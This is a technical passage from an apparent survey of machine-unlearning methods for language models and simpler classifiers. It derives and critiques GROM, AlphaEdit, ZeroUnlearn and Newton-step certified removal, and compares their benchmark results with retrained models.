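The vector u has length one and points in the direction that most directly raises that token's score. For an MLP edit, it comes from the token's row in W_out, the output head. β is the strength of the edit. The factor α, between 0 and 1, spares words that are common everywhere:

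α = max(0, 1 − frequency in retained data / frequency in forget set)

If "Warsaw" accounts for 0.2% of the tokens in the forget set and 0.05% of the retained tokens, α is 0.75. A word like "the", which is about equally common in both, has an α near zero.

This target does not depend on the vector that W currently produces, so choosing β requires experiment. On one benchmark, raising β to 45 improved a combined forgetting score from 0.20 to 0.87 while general performance stayed at 0.60. Raising β to 200 improved the forgetting score to 0.98 but reduced general performance to 0.13.

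Lowering the scores of particular words does little in a multiple-choice test, because the model only has to pick a letter. For these tests, Batorski and colleagues use representation corruption, which sets every column of D to cu, where u is now a random unit vector and c is a fixed strength. This adds a large meaningless component to the residual stream that later layers receive whenever the topic comes up.

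Because D is the leftmost factor in the formula for P, the edit can change outputs only along combinations of D's columns. Under representation corruption, the only such direction is u, so the edit leaves the part of each output orthogonal to u unchanged, even when the output has thousands of components. A probe that reads the edited layer's output and ignores u will therefore find whatever it would have found before the edit. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that GROM does more than mask the content.

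### What the theorem covers

Batorski and colleagues prove that P is the unique minimum of the objective for one matrix, one set of keys and one choice of D. Some protection for the retained data follows from that. The minimum cannot have a higher loss than making no change, and making no change costs (w_f/s)‖D‖². Hence

(1/r)‖PX_r‖² ≤ (w_f/w_r)(1/s)‖D‖²

With the weights used on one benchmark, w_f = 1 and w_r = 100, the typical (root-mean-square) shift in a retained output is at most a tenth of the typical shift requested for the forget outputs. This bound is useful, but it is weaker than the abstract's claim of "strictly preserving its behavior on retained data", and it covers only the retained keys that the editor sampled.

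The theorem does not guarantee zero error on either set of keys, and it does not cover inputs outside them. Suppose the keys in the worked example had a third coordinate, and a reworded question produced the key (0, 0, 1). P would multiply it to zero, so the matrix would return exactly its old output. How far real keys for reworded questions overlap with the collected or retained keys has to be measured.

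The objective covers only the matrix being edited. For TOFU, GROM edits five or six MLP layers near the end of the network, one after another, recomputing the keys each time. As with MEMIT, each update is optimal only for its own layer, given the edits before it. The attention heads keep whatever links between subjects and attributes they had, and the hidden states below the first edited layer are identical to those of the original model.

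The objective also does not measure information. Its forget term measures how far the edited output is from a requested output, so an edit can bring that term close to zero while a decoder still recovers the fact from the edited output. Proving that the information is gone would require a different argument, about every output the edited network can produce or about the weights themselves.

### What the deletion-influence theorem measures

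A second theorem in the GROM paper seems closer to what a privacy regulator would want. It gives the exact influence of a single forget example. Batorski and colleagues present it as a way to audit deletion requests, and write that a provider must be able to state what a user's data contributed to the released model.

The calculation compares the update P with P₋ᵢ, the update the formula would have produced if example i had not been on the list to forget. Removing the example subtracts (w_f/s)C_iC_iᵀ from A, where C_i contains that example's keys. A standard identity then gives the new inverse from the old one and requires inverting only a small matrix, with as many rows as the example has tokens. The difference P − P₋ᵢ is exact and quick to compute, as long as the weight per token stays fixed.

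The worked example has only one forget key. Without it, D is empty and the update is zero, so the example's influence is all of P, whether the original model saw the fact once in training or ten thousand times. The theorem measures what a request contributed to the edit, not what the example contributed to the original weights, which depends on a training history that the formula does not include.

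Across 400 forget examples, an example's influence on the update had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the amount of distinctive vocabulary it contained, but its correlation with how well the original model could reproduce the answer was below 0.1 in absolute value. This is unsurprising under token suppression because α depends only on word counts, so an answer the model had never learned would receive as strong a push as one it had memorized. The largest influence of any one example fell from 17% of the update's size with 40 examples to 4% with 400, which shows that no single request dominated the edit, but not that the traces of any example are small.

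### Results beside unedited and retrained models

Batorski and colleagues tested GROM on four benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about invented authors, and the model must forget 5% or 10% of them. MUSE uses news articles or the Harry Potter novels as the forget set. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and they used the biology questions. For ZsRE, they used the test code that Lin and colleagues released with ZeroUnlearn, with 50 facts to forget in each run. Only TOFU and MUSE come with retrained models.

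| Benchmark | Measure | Unedited | Retrained | GROM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5% | Probability of forgotten answers | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| TOFU 5% | General utility (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| TOFU 10% | Probability of forgotten answers | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| TOFU 10% | General utility (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| MUSE News | Verbatim recall of forget set | 58.29 | 20.75 | 15.68 |
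| MUSE News | Knowledge of forget set | 62.93 | 33.32 | 24.01 |
| MUSE News | Knowledge of retained data (higher is better) | 54.31 | 53.79 | 26.37 |
| MUSE Books | Verbatim recall of forget set | 99.56 | 14.30 | 2.40 |
| MUSE Books | Knowledge of forget set | 58.32 | 28.90 | 36.89 |
| MUSE Books | Knowledge of retained data (higher is better) | 67.01 | 74.50 | 65.56 |
| WMDP biology | Accuracy on hazardous questions | 0.73 | – | 0.29 |
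| WMDP biology | Accuracy on general knowledge (higher is better) | 0.65 | – | 0.55 |
| ZsRE, 3B model | Forget score | 32.82 | – | 3.52 |
| ZsRE, 3B model | Forget score, reworded questions | 32.23 | – | 4.15 |
| ZsRE, 3B model | Accuracy on other facts (higher is better) | 28.12 | – | 28.04 |

The TOFU results are impressive as suppression. The edit took under two minutes on one processor and left the overall utility score unchanged. However, that score averages nine measures, and some of them changed considerably. In the 5% test, overlap with reference answers fell from 0.93 to 0.72 for real authors and from 0.98 to 0.83 for the retained invented authors, but gains on other measures offset these losses.

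GROM also lowers the probability of the forgotten answers on TOFU far more than retraining does. In the 5% test, the retrained model gives those answers an average length-adjusted probability of 0.15, while the figure after GROM rounds to zero. This difference counts against GROM under the retraining standard.

On the Harry Potter books, the edit reduces verbatim recall to 2.40, far below the retrained model's 14.30. But the edited model still scores 36.89 on questions about the content, against 28.90 for the retrained model. GROM closes about 73% of the gap between the unedited and retrained models on these questions, leaving some knowledge that retraining would have removed. Suppressing the next token of a passage evidently does more to stop recitation than to stop the model from answering questions about the plot. On the news articles, knowledge of the forget set falls below the retrained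 level, but the model also loses half its knowledge of the retained articles.

The best evidence for GROM on MUSE is a membership test, which measures how well an attacker can tell forgotten text from text the model never saw. The score is the percentage difference from the retrained model, so zero is ideal. GROM moved it from −98.71 to −3.80 on News and from −56.32 to −0.22 on Books. The attack relies on the probabilities the model gives to the text, so information could still remain in the hidden states when the score is good.

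Applying the representation-corruption target to a single MLP layer lowers accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. General-knowledge accuracy also falls by ten points. Without a retrained model for comparison, the drop on WMDP shows little more than that the edited model cannot use the hazardous knowledge to choose an answer.

GROM's margin over other formulas is widest on ZsRE. The forget score is the percentage of questions for which the model still predicts the original answer, and MEMIT lowered it only from 32.82 to 32.32 on the 3B model. But Wang and colleagues, using a different target and measure, found that MEMIT removed more than 95% of the ZsRE answers that GPT-2 XL had known. They could not get it to edit Llama-2 nearly as well, and suspected that the settings were the cause. These results and the similarity of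 the two formulas suggest that much of the gap between GROM and MEMIT on ZsRE may come from the choice of target and tuning.

GROM's score of 3.52 comes from editing only the output head. Batorski and colleagues set the strength of the MLP edits to zero, which leaves the MLP weights unchanged. For any given prompt, every hidden state is therefore the same in the edited model as in the original, so a probe trained to read the forgotten answers from those states would do equally well before and after the edit.

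## Updates that project outputs away from the forgotten content

GROM shifts an unwanted output by a chosen vector and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. A projection instead deletes a vector's entire component along chosen directions, however large it is. This sounds much closer to removal, and ZeroUnlearn, the method behind the claim of "complete removal", is based on projection.

### What a projection deletes

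The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it maps to zero. Take the one-row matrix vᵀ = (0.6, 0.8). It maps (0.8, −0.6) and all its multiples to zero, so its null space is the line through that vector. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ

projects any vector onto this line by subtracting its component along v. For (1, 0), the component is 0.6v = (0.36, 0.48), which leaves (0.64, −0.48). Applying P again changes nothing, so P² = P.

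A projection destroys only the information carried by the component along v and preserves anything encoded at right angles to v. For example, the vector (1.6, 0.8), which is (1, 0) plus v, also projects to (0.64, −0.48), so no one can tell from the result alone which of the two vectors was the input.

A projector can multiply a weight matrix on the right, where it acts on the keys before they reach the weights, or on the left, where it acts on the outputs. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two corresponding purposes, protecting the directions used by the retained data and suppressing the directions used by the forget data. AlphaEdit does the first and ZeroUnlearn does the second.

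### AlphaEdit protects the retained keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from the same problem as MEMIT. They collect keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. The eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, or in practice very small ones, span the directions that the retained keys do not use. Let N be the projector onto those directions. The edited matrix is W + ΔN, and since NK₀ = 0,

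(W + ΔN)K₀ = WK₀

whatever Δ is. The editor can then drop the term that protects the retained outputs and fit only the new ones, with a ridge penalty. For a single key k and a requested shift r, the solution is

ΔN = r kᵀN / (1 + kᵀNk)

The edit moves the output for k by a fraction s/(1 + s) of the requested shift, where s = kᵀNk is the squared length of the component of k orthogonal to the retained keys. For example, if the retained keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the key (1, 1, 3) has s = 9, and the edit achieves 90% of the shift. The key (1, 1, 0) has s = 0, so the edit does nothing. Wang and colleagues, whose unlearning method uses the same kind of projector, note more generally that no permitted update can change the forget representations if the projector sends them to zero.

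The exact part of AlphaEdit applies only to the knowledge it is meant to preserve. It does not constrain how much of the old content remains, which depends on the target, as it does for MEMIT.

The projection protects only some of the model's other knowledge. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 98.9% of the facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the AlphaEdit model's score on prompts about closely related subjects fell from 89.5 to 67.9, presumably because the keys for those prompts were not among the directions that N protects. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures and then made more edits. By 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only about half the time, which is chance level. One of them, GPT-J, had recovered to 97.8% by 10,000 edits,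 but they could not say whether the recovery was real.

The method also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the Gemma-2 failure to a normalisation step that rescales whatever the edit adds to the MLP's output before it reaches the residual stream.

Batorski and colleagues tested AlphaEdit as an unlearning method on TOFU's invented authors. In the 5% test, the overlap between the model's own answers and the forgotten ones fell from 0.96 to 0.06. Extraction strength, the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts correctly when given the preceding words, fell only from 0.95 to 0.92, while a retrained model scored 0.07. The edited model apparently no longer produced the answers from the question alone but could still complete them when given the opening words.

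### Deriving ZeroUnlearn

Lin and colleagues work on the output side. Let K_f hold the forget keys, one per fact, and let M_f = WK_f hold the outputs they currently produce. M_n holds neutral target outputs, such as one that leads the model to an end-of-text marker. K₀ and M₀ = WK₀ are the retained keys and their outputs. The ideal edited matrix W′ would minimise

‖M_fᵀW′K_f‖² + ‖W′K_f − M_n‖² + ‖W′K₀ − M₀‖²

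The first term is new, and it is zero when every updated forget output is at right angles to every old one. The second pulls the forget outputs towards the neutral target, and the third keeps the retained outputs where they were.

Lin and colleagues do not add a change to W. They multiply it on the left by a square matrix, so that W′ = DW. (This D is unrelated to the matrix of requested shifts in GROM.) To make the first term vanish, they take the singular value decomposition

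M_fᵀ = UΣVᵀ

and keep only the non-zero singular values, so that the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old forget outputs. The projector

P = I − VVᵀ

deletes those directions. Since VᵀV = I,

M_fᵀP = UΣVᵀ − UΣVᵀVVᵀ = 0

Requiring D = PD therefore gives M_fᵀD = 0, and the first term drops out of the problem. What remains, with an added penalty on changing W, is to minimise

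‖DWK_f − M_n‖² + ‖DWK₀ − M₀‖² + ‖DW − W‖²

Everything D produces lies in the directions that P keeps, so D can only match the part of each target that lies there too. Replacing M_n, M₀ and W as targets by PM_n, PM₀ and PW changes the loss by a constant. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

DW(B + I)Wᵀ = P(A + W)Wᵀ

where A = M_nK_fᵀ + M₀K₀ᵀ and B = K_fK_fᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ. Hence

D = P(A + W)Wᵀ(W(B + I)Wᵀ)⁻¹

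which is the solution in Lin and colleagues' Lemma 4.1. Everything to the right of P is what the formula would give with no orthogonality condition at all. ZeroUnlearn is thus an ordinary least-squares edit followed by a projection.

### What is exact

For any key q, the edited matrix produces DWq, and

M_fᵀ(DWq) = (M_fᵀD)Wq = 0

Up to rounding, the edited layer can no longer produce an output with any component along the old forget outputs. This guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of target, and it isn't weakened by a ridge penalty, as GROM's cancellation is. It also holds for every input, including rewordings and languages that the editor never considered, whereas none of the least-squares updates offers a guarantee that broad.

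The projection applies to every input, including the retained ones, so it can also alter outputs that the model should keep. If the output for Pierre Curie has a component along the old output for Marie Curie, the projection deletes that component as well. Retained outputs must change by at least their component in the deleted directions, so the claim that the design "elegantly" avoids the trade-off between forgetting and capacity is overstated. The loss may be minor for small forget sets. The layer outputs of the Llama-3.2 model that Lin and colleagues used have 3,072 dimensions, so forgetting 50 facts removes at most 50 of them, but forgetting a thousand can remove almost a third.

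M_f comes from averaged keys, as in ROME, so the output in a real sentence may include parts that the deleted directions do not cover. Other layers can also still add a component along M_f to the residual stream, so the choice of layer matters.

### Why right angles are not enough

Suppose a model's output has four coordinates, and let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. The model produces e₁ if the secret is "Warsaw" and e₂ if it is "Kraków". An update sends e₁ to e₃ and e₂ to e₄. Both new outputs are at right angles to both old ones, so the first term of the objective is exactly zero. A decoder that reads the third and fourth coordinates can still tell the secrets apart every time. If the two cities are equally likely, the output carries one bit of information about the secret both before and after the update.

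Orthogonality compares the new outputs with the old ones. Whether information survives depends on how the new outputs compare with each other.

If the update sent both e₁ and e₂ to the same neutral target vector, this layer's output could not be used to tell which secret the model had learned. The two outputs would have to match exactly, both for the averaged keys used in the formula and for the keys that occur in real sentences. A least-squares solution generally achieves only an approximate match.

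A small example shows how the difference can survive. Let W be the identity matrix, so each key equals its old output, and give e₁ and e₂ the same neutral target, e₃. With no retained data, the formula sends both to 0.5e₃ and the difference disappears. If we add one retained key, (1, 0, 0, 1), which overlaps with e₁, the formula sends e₁ to 0.4e₃ and e₂ to 0.5e₃. Both outputs are still orthogonal to the old ones and point in the neutral direction, but a decoder can tell them apart by length.

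### The missing directions are visible in the weights

The guarantee also means that releasing the edited model can reveal which output directions were removed. Normally W can produce outputs in every direction. After the update, DW cannot produce anything along the old forget outputs, and a singular value decomposition of the edited matrix will show which directions are missing. These are exactly the directions spanned by M_f, unless the least-squares part of the formula removes others.

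With a single forgotten fact, the one missing direction is the old output, apart from its length and sign. Someone without access to the original model could calculate it, add it back to the residual stream at "Curie", and see whether the model answers "Warsaw". With 50 facts, the same calculation gives a 50-dimensional space but doesn't show which vector belongs to which fact. Lin and colleagues report no such attack, so how much it would recover in practice is unknown. But by the recovery standard, an update has not removed the old output if someone can still calculate it from the new weights.

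### Fifty facts at a time

In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues drew 50 facts at random, edited three MLP layers, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The 0% result came from Llama-3.1 on Multi-CounterFact (MCF). Llama-3.2 reached 0.40%. Qwen-3 also reached 0%, but it started at only 14.40%, and the older editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit also brought it below 1%.

The other collections of facts look very different. The table gives the forget scores for 50 facts, and the figures for unedited Llama come from Batorski and colleagues. MQuAKE is a set of questions designed to test chains of facts, which Lin and colleagues split into single steps.

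| Facts | Model | Unedited | After ZeroUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCF | Qwen-3 | 14.40 | 0.00 |
| ZsRE | Llama-3.2 | 32.82 | 27.85 |
| ZsRE | Llama-3.1 | 40.42 | 32.67 |
| ZsRE | Qwen-3 | 30.63 | 25.35 |
| MQuAKE | Qwen-3 | 29.16 | 22.98 |

Outside MCF, the score fell by roughly a fifth at most. On RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, it fell by about four or five points from near 39. All these edits satisfy M_fᵀD = 0, even those that left most of the correct answers intact. Exact orthogonality at the edited layers evidently does not guarantee that the model stops answering correctly.

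In an ablation that kept the projection but removed the neutral target, Llama-3.2 scored 30.03 on ZsRE, so the projection alone accounts for a little over half of a five-point drop. Lin and colleagues conclude that projection alone is "insufficient for complete erasure". The choice of target text hardly matters, since the end-of-text marker, "I don't know." and "Hello." gave ZsRE scores within a point of each other.

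The meaning of a zero score is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues define the score as an average probability, but Batorski and colleagues, who used the released test code for ZsRE, describe it as a count of surviving answers. The MCF scores fit a count better, because in the tests with a single sample of 1,000 facts they are all multiples of 0.1, a pattern that averages of probabilities would be very unlikely to produce. If the score is a count, 0% means only that the original answer was never the model's first choice, so an attacker allowed several guesses could still recover it.

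Batorski and colleagues also include ZeroUnlearn in their comparison on 50 ZsRE facts. Their result for Llama-3.2, 27.85 with a standard deviation of 3.87, matches Lin and colleagues' to two decimal places. Batorski and colleagues either repeated the same runs with the same seeds or reused the published numbers, so the agreement adds little independent evidence.

Their TOFU results are more informative, because Lin and colleagues did not use that benchmark. In the test of forgetting 5% of the data, ZeroUnlearn lowered the probability of the forgotten answers from 0.99 to 0.20, close to the retrained model's 0.15, and its extraction strength matched the retrained model's at 0.07. General utility fell from 0.62 to 0.51. In the 10% test, on a smaller model, the probability fell only to 0.53, compared with 0.12 for the retrained model, and utility fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The 10% test has 400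 answers to forget, and the smaller model's layer outputs have 2,048 dimensions, so the projection may delete up to a fifth of those dimensions.

### A thousand facts

For larger forget sets, Lin and colleagues switch to a variant that adds a change to W, as AlphaEdit does, and confines it to directions the retained keys do not use. The orthogonality condition becomes a penalty, so it no longer holds exactly, and it applies only to the forget keys. The change X solves

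QXH + X = Z

where Q = M_fM_fᵀ + I, H = NK_fK_fᵀN, and Z is a known matrix. Lin and colleagues rewrite this as one equation for all the entries of X together. For layers of width d, that means inverting a matrix with d² rows and d² columns, at a cost of O(d⁶). At d = 1,000, the matrix would have a trillion entries. They therefore search for the solution by gradient descent and call the result ZeroUnlearn-GD.

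The obstacle comes only from how the problem was rewritten. Q and H are symmetric, so in the coordinates given by their eigenvectors, each entry of X is the matching entry of Z divided by λᵢγⱼ + 1, where λᵢ and γⱼ are eigenvalues of Q and H. Finding the eigenvectors takes O(d³) time, so an exact solution is feasible. The problem is also convex, so gradient descent should reach the same answer if it runs for long enough.

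The original formula does not have this cost, and Lin and colleagues ran it on 1,000 facts too, in under four hours. The results for Llama-3.2 allow a comparison:

| Method | MCF forget score | MCF accuracy on related facts | ZsRE forget score | ZsRE accuracy on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.10 | 20.59 | 33.76 | 29.55 |
| MEMIT | 13.80 | 17.75 | 29.78 | 29.16 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.40 | 15.68 | 27.66 | 28.04 |
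| ZeroUnlearn (closed form) | 6.73 | 12.20 | 20.67 | 20.48 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.00 | 12.41 | 25.29 | 25.32 |

On MCF, the gradient variant reduces the score from 22.10 to zero, but accuracy on related facts falls by two-fifths. On ZsRE, three-quarters of the original score remains. Ordinary fine-tuning towards a new answer gives about the same ZsRE score, 25.13, but does more damage to the model's predictions of general text.

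The closed form forgets more on ZsRE, with a drop of 39%, but its accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep drops by 31%, so much of the apparent forgetting looks like general damage. AlphaEdit, which has no orthogonality term, comes within 1.4 points of ZeroUnlearn-GD on MCF and 2.4 on ZsRE. Most of the effect seems to come from redirecting forget keys to a neutral output, which both methods do.

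### The picture offered as confirmation

Apart from the scores, Lin and colleagues' main evidence for removal is a two-dimensional plot of the MLP outputs for the forget set at layer 16 of Llama-3.2, before and after the edit. They made the plot with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The outputs after ZeroUnlearn form a separate cluster from the originals, while those after MEMIT or AlphaEdit overlap with the originals. They write that the separation "confirms" that their method removes the sensitive information from the feature space.

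The plot confirms that the outputs moved, but the projection makes that almost inevitable. Adding the same large vector to every output would also produce two well-separated clusters, and subtracting it would recover every original output exactly. The example with e₃ and e₄ would also pass this test. A two-dimensional plot is particularly poorly suited to showing what remains, because the largest variation in the combined data may well be the shift between the clusters. Differences within the new cluster, which could identify the individual answers, may lie in the thousands of dimensions that the plot leaves out.

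A better test would be to train a probe on the edited outputs, using a retrained model for comparison, but Lin and colleagues do not report such a test. Overlap in the plot is also weak evidence about behaviour. AlphaEdit's outputs stay close to the originals in the plot, but with 1,000 MCF facts it cut the share of surviving answers from 22.1% to 1.4%.

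## Newton-step updates and certified removal

Newton-step updates are meant to produce the weights that retraining without the deleted data would have given. For least-squares regression, the result is exact. For some other simple models it is close, and a proof can establish a limit on how much the remaining difference reveals about the deleted data. These proofs do not extend to language models.

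### Deriving the step

Let L_r(w) be the training loss on the retained data and L_f(w) the loss on the forget set. The original training minimised their sum and arrived at the weights w*. Write g_r and g_f for the gradients of the two losses at w*, and H for the Hessian of L_r, the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small change s in the weights,

L_r(w* + s) ≈ L_r(w*) + g_rᵀs + ½ sᵀHs

The right-hand side is lowest where its derivative, g_r + Hs, is zero, so s = −H⁻¹g_r. Since w* minimises the sum of the two losses, their gradients cancel there and g_r = −g_f. The updated weights are therefore

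w_new = w* + H⁻¹g_f

The gradient g_f comes from the deleted examples alone, but the Hessian H depends on the retained data. The term H⁻¹g_f is also known as an influence function. Statisticians first used it to find anomalous data points by calculating how much a fit would change without them (He, Yang and Chang, 2025, *Beyond Uniform Deletion*).

Suppose a model predicts y = θx and its training data are the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 4). The sum of squared errors is lowest at θ = 2, the average of the three y values. Deleting the third point leaves a loss of 2(θ − 1)² on the other two, which has a slope of 4 and a second derivative of 4 at θ = 2. The Newton step is −4/4 = −1, so the update gives θ = 1, the same value as retraining on the two remaining points.

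Squared error is quadratic, so the approximation above has no error and the step is exact. Guo and colleagues point out that this holds for least-squares regression in general. The update then achieves certified removal with ε = 0 and requires no random noise.

### Why logistic regression needs more

Logistic regression turns a score θ into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and its loss is not quadratic. Suppose a model without input features is fitted to two positive and two negative examples. The fitted score is θ = 0, a probability of one half. If one negative example is deleted, retraining gives a probability of two thirds, or θ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The loss on the remaining three examples has a slope of −0.5 and a second derivative of 0.75 at θ = 0, so the Newton step goes to 0.667. The step falls short of the retrained value because it uses the curvature at θ = 0, and the curvature decreases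 as θ moves away from zero.

At θ = 0.667, the retained loss still has a slope of about −0.018. The slope would be zero at the retrained solution, so this leftover gradient indicates how far the updated θ is from that solution.

Guo and colleagues limit the leftover gradient without having to retrain. It equals the change in the Hessian over the step, multiplied by the step. A short step makes both factors small, so the leftover shrinks with the square of the step's length. For n training examples whose inputs have length at most one, and a ridge penalty of (λn/2)‖w‖², they prove that its length is at most

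4γG² / (λ²(n − 1))

where G is the largest gradient that any one example can have and γ limits how fast the curvature can change. Logistic regression has G = 1 and γ = 1/4, which reduces the bound to 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.01. With λ = 0.01 it is 1. A second bound, calculated from the actual data, was several orders of magnitude tighter in a test on handwritten digits.

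### How noise hides the leftover gradient

The gradient left after the update can reveal the deleted example through its direction, even when its norm is very small. Guo and colleagues therefore add randomness during training, before any deletion request. The developer draws a random vector b and adds the small linear term bᵀw to the training loss.

Suppose an update with tilt b leaves a gradient u. The updated weights then exactly minimize the retained loss with tilt b − u, so someone who sees only the weights cannot tell whether they came from the update with tilt b or from retraining with tilt b − u. If u is small compared with a typical b, the two tilts are almost equally likely, and the ratio of their probabilities determines ε.

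With Gaussian noise, each component of b needs a standard deviation of cε′/ε, where ε′ is the bound on the leftover gradient. The probability that the guarantee fails is δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so the standard deviation must be about 4.4 times the bound.

A developer has to plan for certified removal, because the method adds noise during training. The certificate compares the updated model with a retrained model that contains the same kind of noise, and this noise reduces accuracy somewhat.

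Another version takes the Newton step first and then adds noise to the resulting weights. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes this method, and *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) gives a sharper analysis of it. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, add more noise in directions where the retained inputs vary little, so that it disturbs predictions less. They also take several Newton steps, which lets the method work when the original and retrained weights are far apart.

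### What the certificate assumes

The proofs depend on four conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. H then has an inverse, and the only weights with zero gradient are the retrained ones.
- The Hessian is bounded and changes at a limited rate, so that the curvature at w* is a fair guide to the curvature nearby.
- Training reached the exact optimum. Otherwise g_r and g_f do not cancel. Guo and colleagues say that their proof can accommodate a small shortfall at the cost of a little extra error.
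- The number of deletions is limited. Leftover gradients add up, and once their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain.

In the worst case, deleting m examples one at a time multiplies the bound by m, while deleting them in one batch multiplies it by roughly m², because the batch update calculates the Hessian only once.

The method can be very practical where its conditions hold. Guo and colleagues trained classifiers on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network trained on separate public images. With ε = 1, the classifiers could handle over 10,000 deletions before they needed retraining. Their accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for ordinary training. A deletion took about half a second, and retraining took about two minutes.

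In one test on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest updates, and removing typical ones required the smallest. Removing unusual examples therefore uses up the noise budget fastest, and models also tend to memorise the details of these examples.

### Errors over successive deletions

Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, examined whether errors must accumulate over successive updates. Each update starts from the previous model and carries over its error. But close to the minimum, a Newton step roughly squares the error, so a small error almost disappears.

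The number of steps each deletion needs depends on whether the developer may keep the unpublished weights, without the added noise, and whether the certificate must cover each release separately or the whole sequence. The weights without noise are a better starting point for the next deletion. A certificate for each release is weaker than one for the whole sequence, because someone who collects every release can compare them.

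| Starting point for the next deletion | Newton steps to certify each release | Newton steps to certify the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Published weights with noise | 2 | 3 |

Shang and colleagues prove that these numbers of steps suffice with high probability, even if the developer eventually deletes a fixed share of the training data. They also prove that fewer steps can fail. In a simulation with 1,200 examples and 300 deletions, they certified the whole sequence and started each update from the published weights. By the last deletion, the starting weights were on average over 3,300 times the permitted distance from the retrained ones. The first Newton step reduced the distance to 139 times the limit, and the accepted weights were well within it.

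The results apply to strongly convex losses with Gaussian inputs. They also assume that deletion requests do not depend on earlier model releases. Shang and colleagues leave dependent requests to future work, but these are likely to matter, since people may ask for deletion because a released model revealed something about them.

### What breaks in deep networks

If the retained loss has a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 1 along some direction, the Newton step moves the weights by 0.01 in that direction. If the curvature is 0.00001, the step moves them by 1,000, far beyond the region where the approximation is accurate. If the curvature is negative, the step moves the weights toward a maximum instead of a minimum, and if it is zero, the formula has no solution.

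Such directions are common in neural networks. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues were at or near zero in a small image classifier with 20,728 weights. They found a similar concentration, along with some negative eigenvalues, in the language model Llama-2 after fine-tuning on TOFU.

Two standard repairs were tested on the small classifier. A pseudo-inverse ignores eigenvalues of exactly zero but not those close to it, while damping adds a small constant to every eigenvalue. When the task was to forget one of ten types of clothing, the average length of the update was 3,709 with the pseudo-inverse and 839 with damping. Accuracy on the other nine types fell from about 90% to about 10%, so the updates erased nearly everything the model had learned.

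Their own method, CuReNU, adds a penalty on the cube of the step's length. This has the same effect as damping, but with a constant that the algorithm sets to suit the problem. The average step length was 0.36. Accuracy on the forgotten type fell to 1.4%, and accuracy on the rest was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% after retraining. But the calculation took 6,355 seconds, while retraining took 61. A faster version, CuReNUS, took 36 seconds and came closer to the retrained model. It finds each step by gradient descent on small samples of data, so it is not a closed-form update.

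CuReNUS can run on a Llama-2 model trained by changing only a small set of added weights. After five rounds of deletion on TOFU, the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the original model and 0.39 after retraining. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect identification, a membership attack scored 99.9 on the updated model and 87.8 on the retrained one. Bui and colleagues suggest that the forget and test questions are easy to tell apart. That may explain the retrained model's high score, but it doesn't explain why the attack scored 12 points higher on the updated model.

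CuReNU's guarantee is also much weaker than a certificate, because it ensures only that the method reaches a point where the retained loss has a small gradient and no strong downward curvature. In a strongly convex problem, any such point would be close to the retrained model. A deep network can have many such points, and the original weights may be one of them. Suppose a network without a ridge penalty has memorised every training example so well that each example's gradient is zero. Then g_f = 0, and the original weights are already a stationary point of the retained loss, even though they still contain the forgotten data. Refitting a layer's associative memory without one of its items failed for the same reason.

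### Certifying only the last layer

Many networks end in a linear classifier, and a developer can certify deletions from that layer while leaving the earlier layers fixed. The certificate covers the whole model only if the earlier layers never learned from the deleted data. For this reason, Guo and colleagues used features learned from public data. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) likewise updates only a model's last few layers and certifies the whole model, because the other layers are public and unchanged.

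If the deleted data shaped the features, the certificate compares the wrong models. It compares the updated last layer with one retrained on the same features, so both models keep whatever information those features contain. The last layer could therefore satisfy ε = 0 without any change to the features.

An image classifier can stop recognising a class while its features still contain information about that class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that, under an idealised arrangement of the features, changing only the last layer can make a network stop recognising a class without harming the others. They also tested methods that update the whole network iteratively. One of these methods, which trains the network on random labels for the forgotten class, reduced accuracy on that class to zero on CIFAR-10, but a linear probe on the features still recognised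 the class 92.5% of the time.

Part of that figure is weak evidence about unlearning, because the probe scored 77.4% on a retrained network that had never seen the class. On CIFAR-100, the probe even scored higher on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the network trained on random labels (79.0%). *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) reports that probes recognise unseen classes more easily in more accurate retrained networks. On CIFAR-10, therefore, only the 15-point gap over the retrained network is evidence of residual information.

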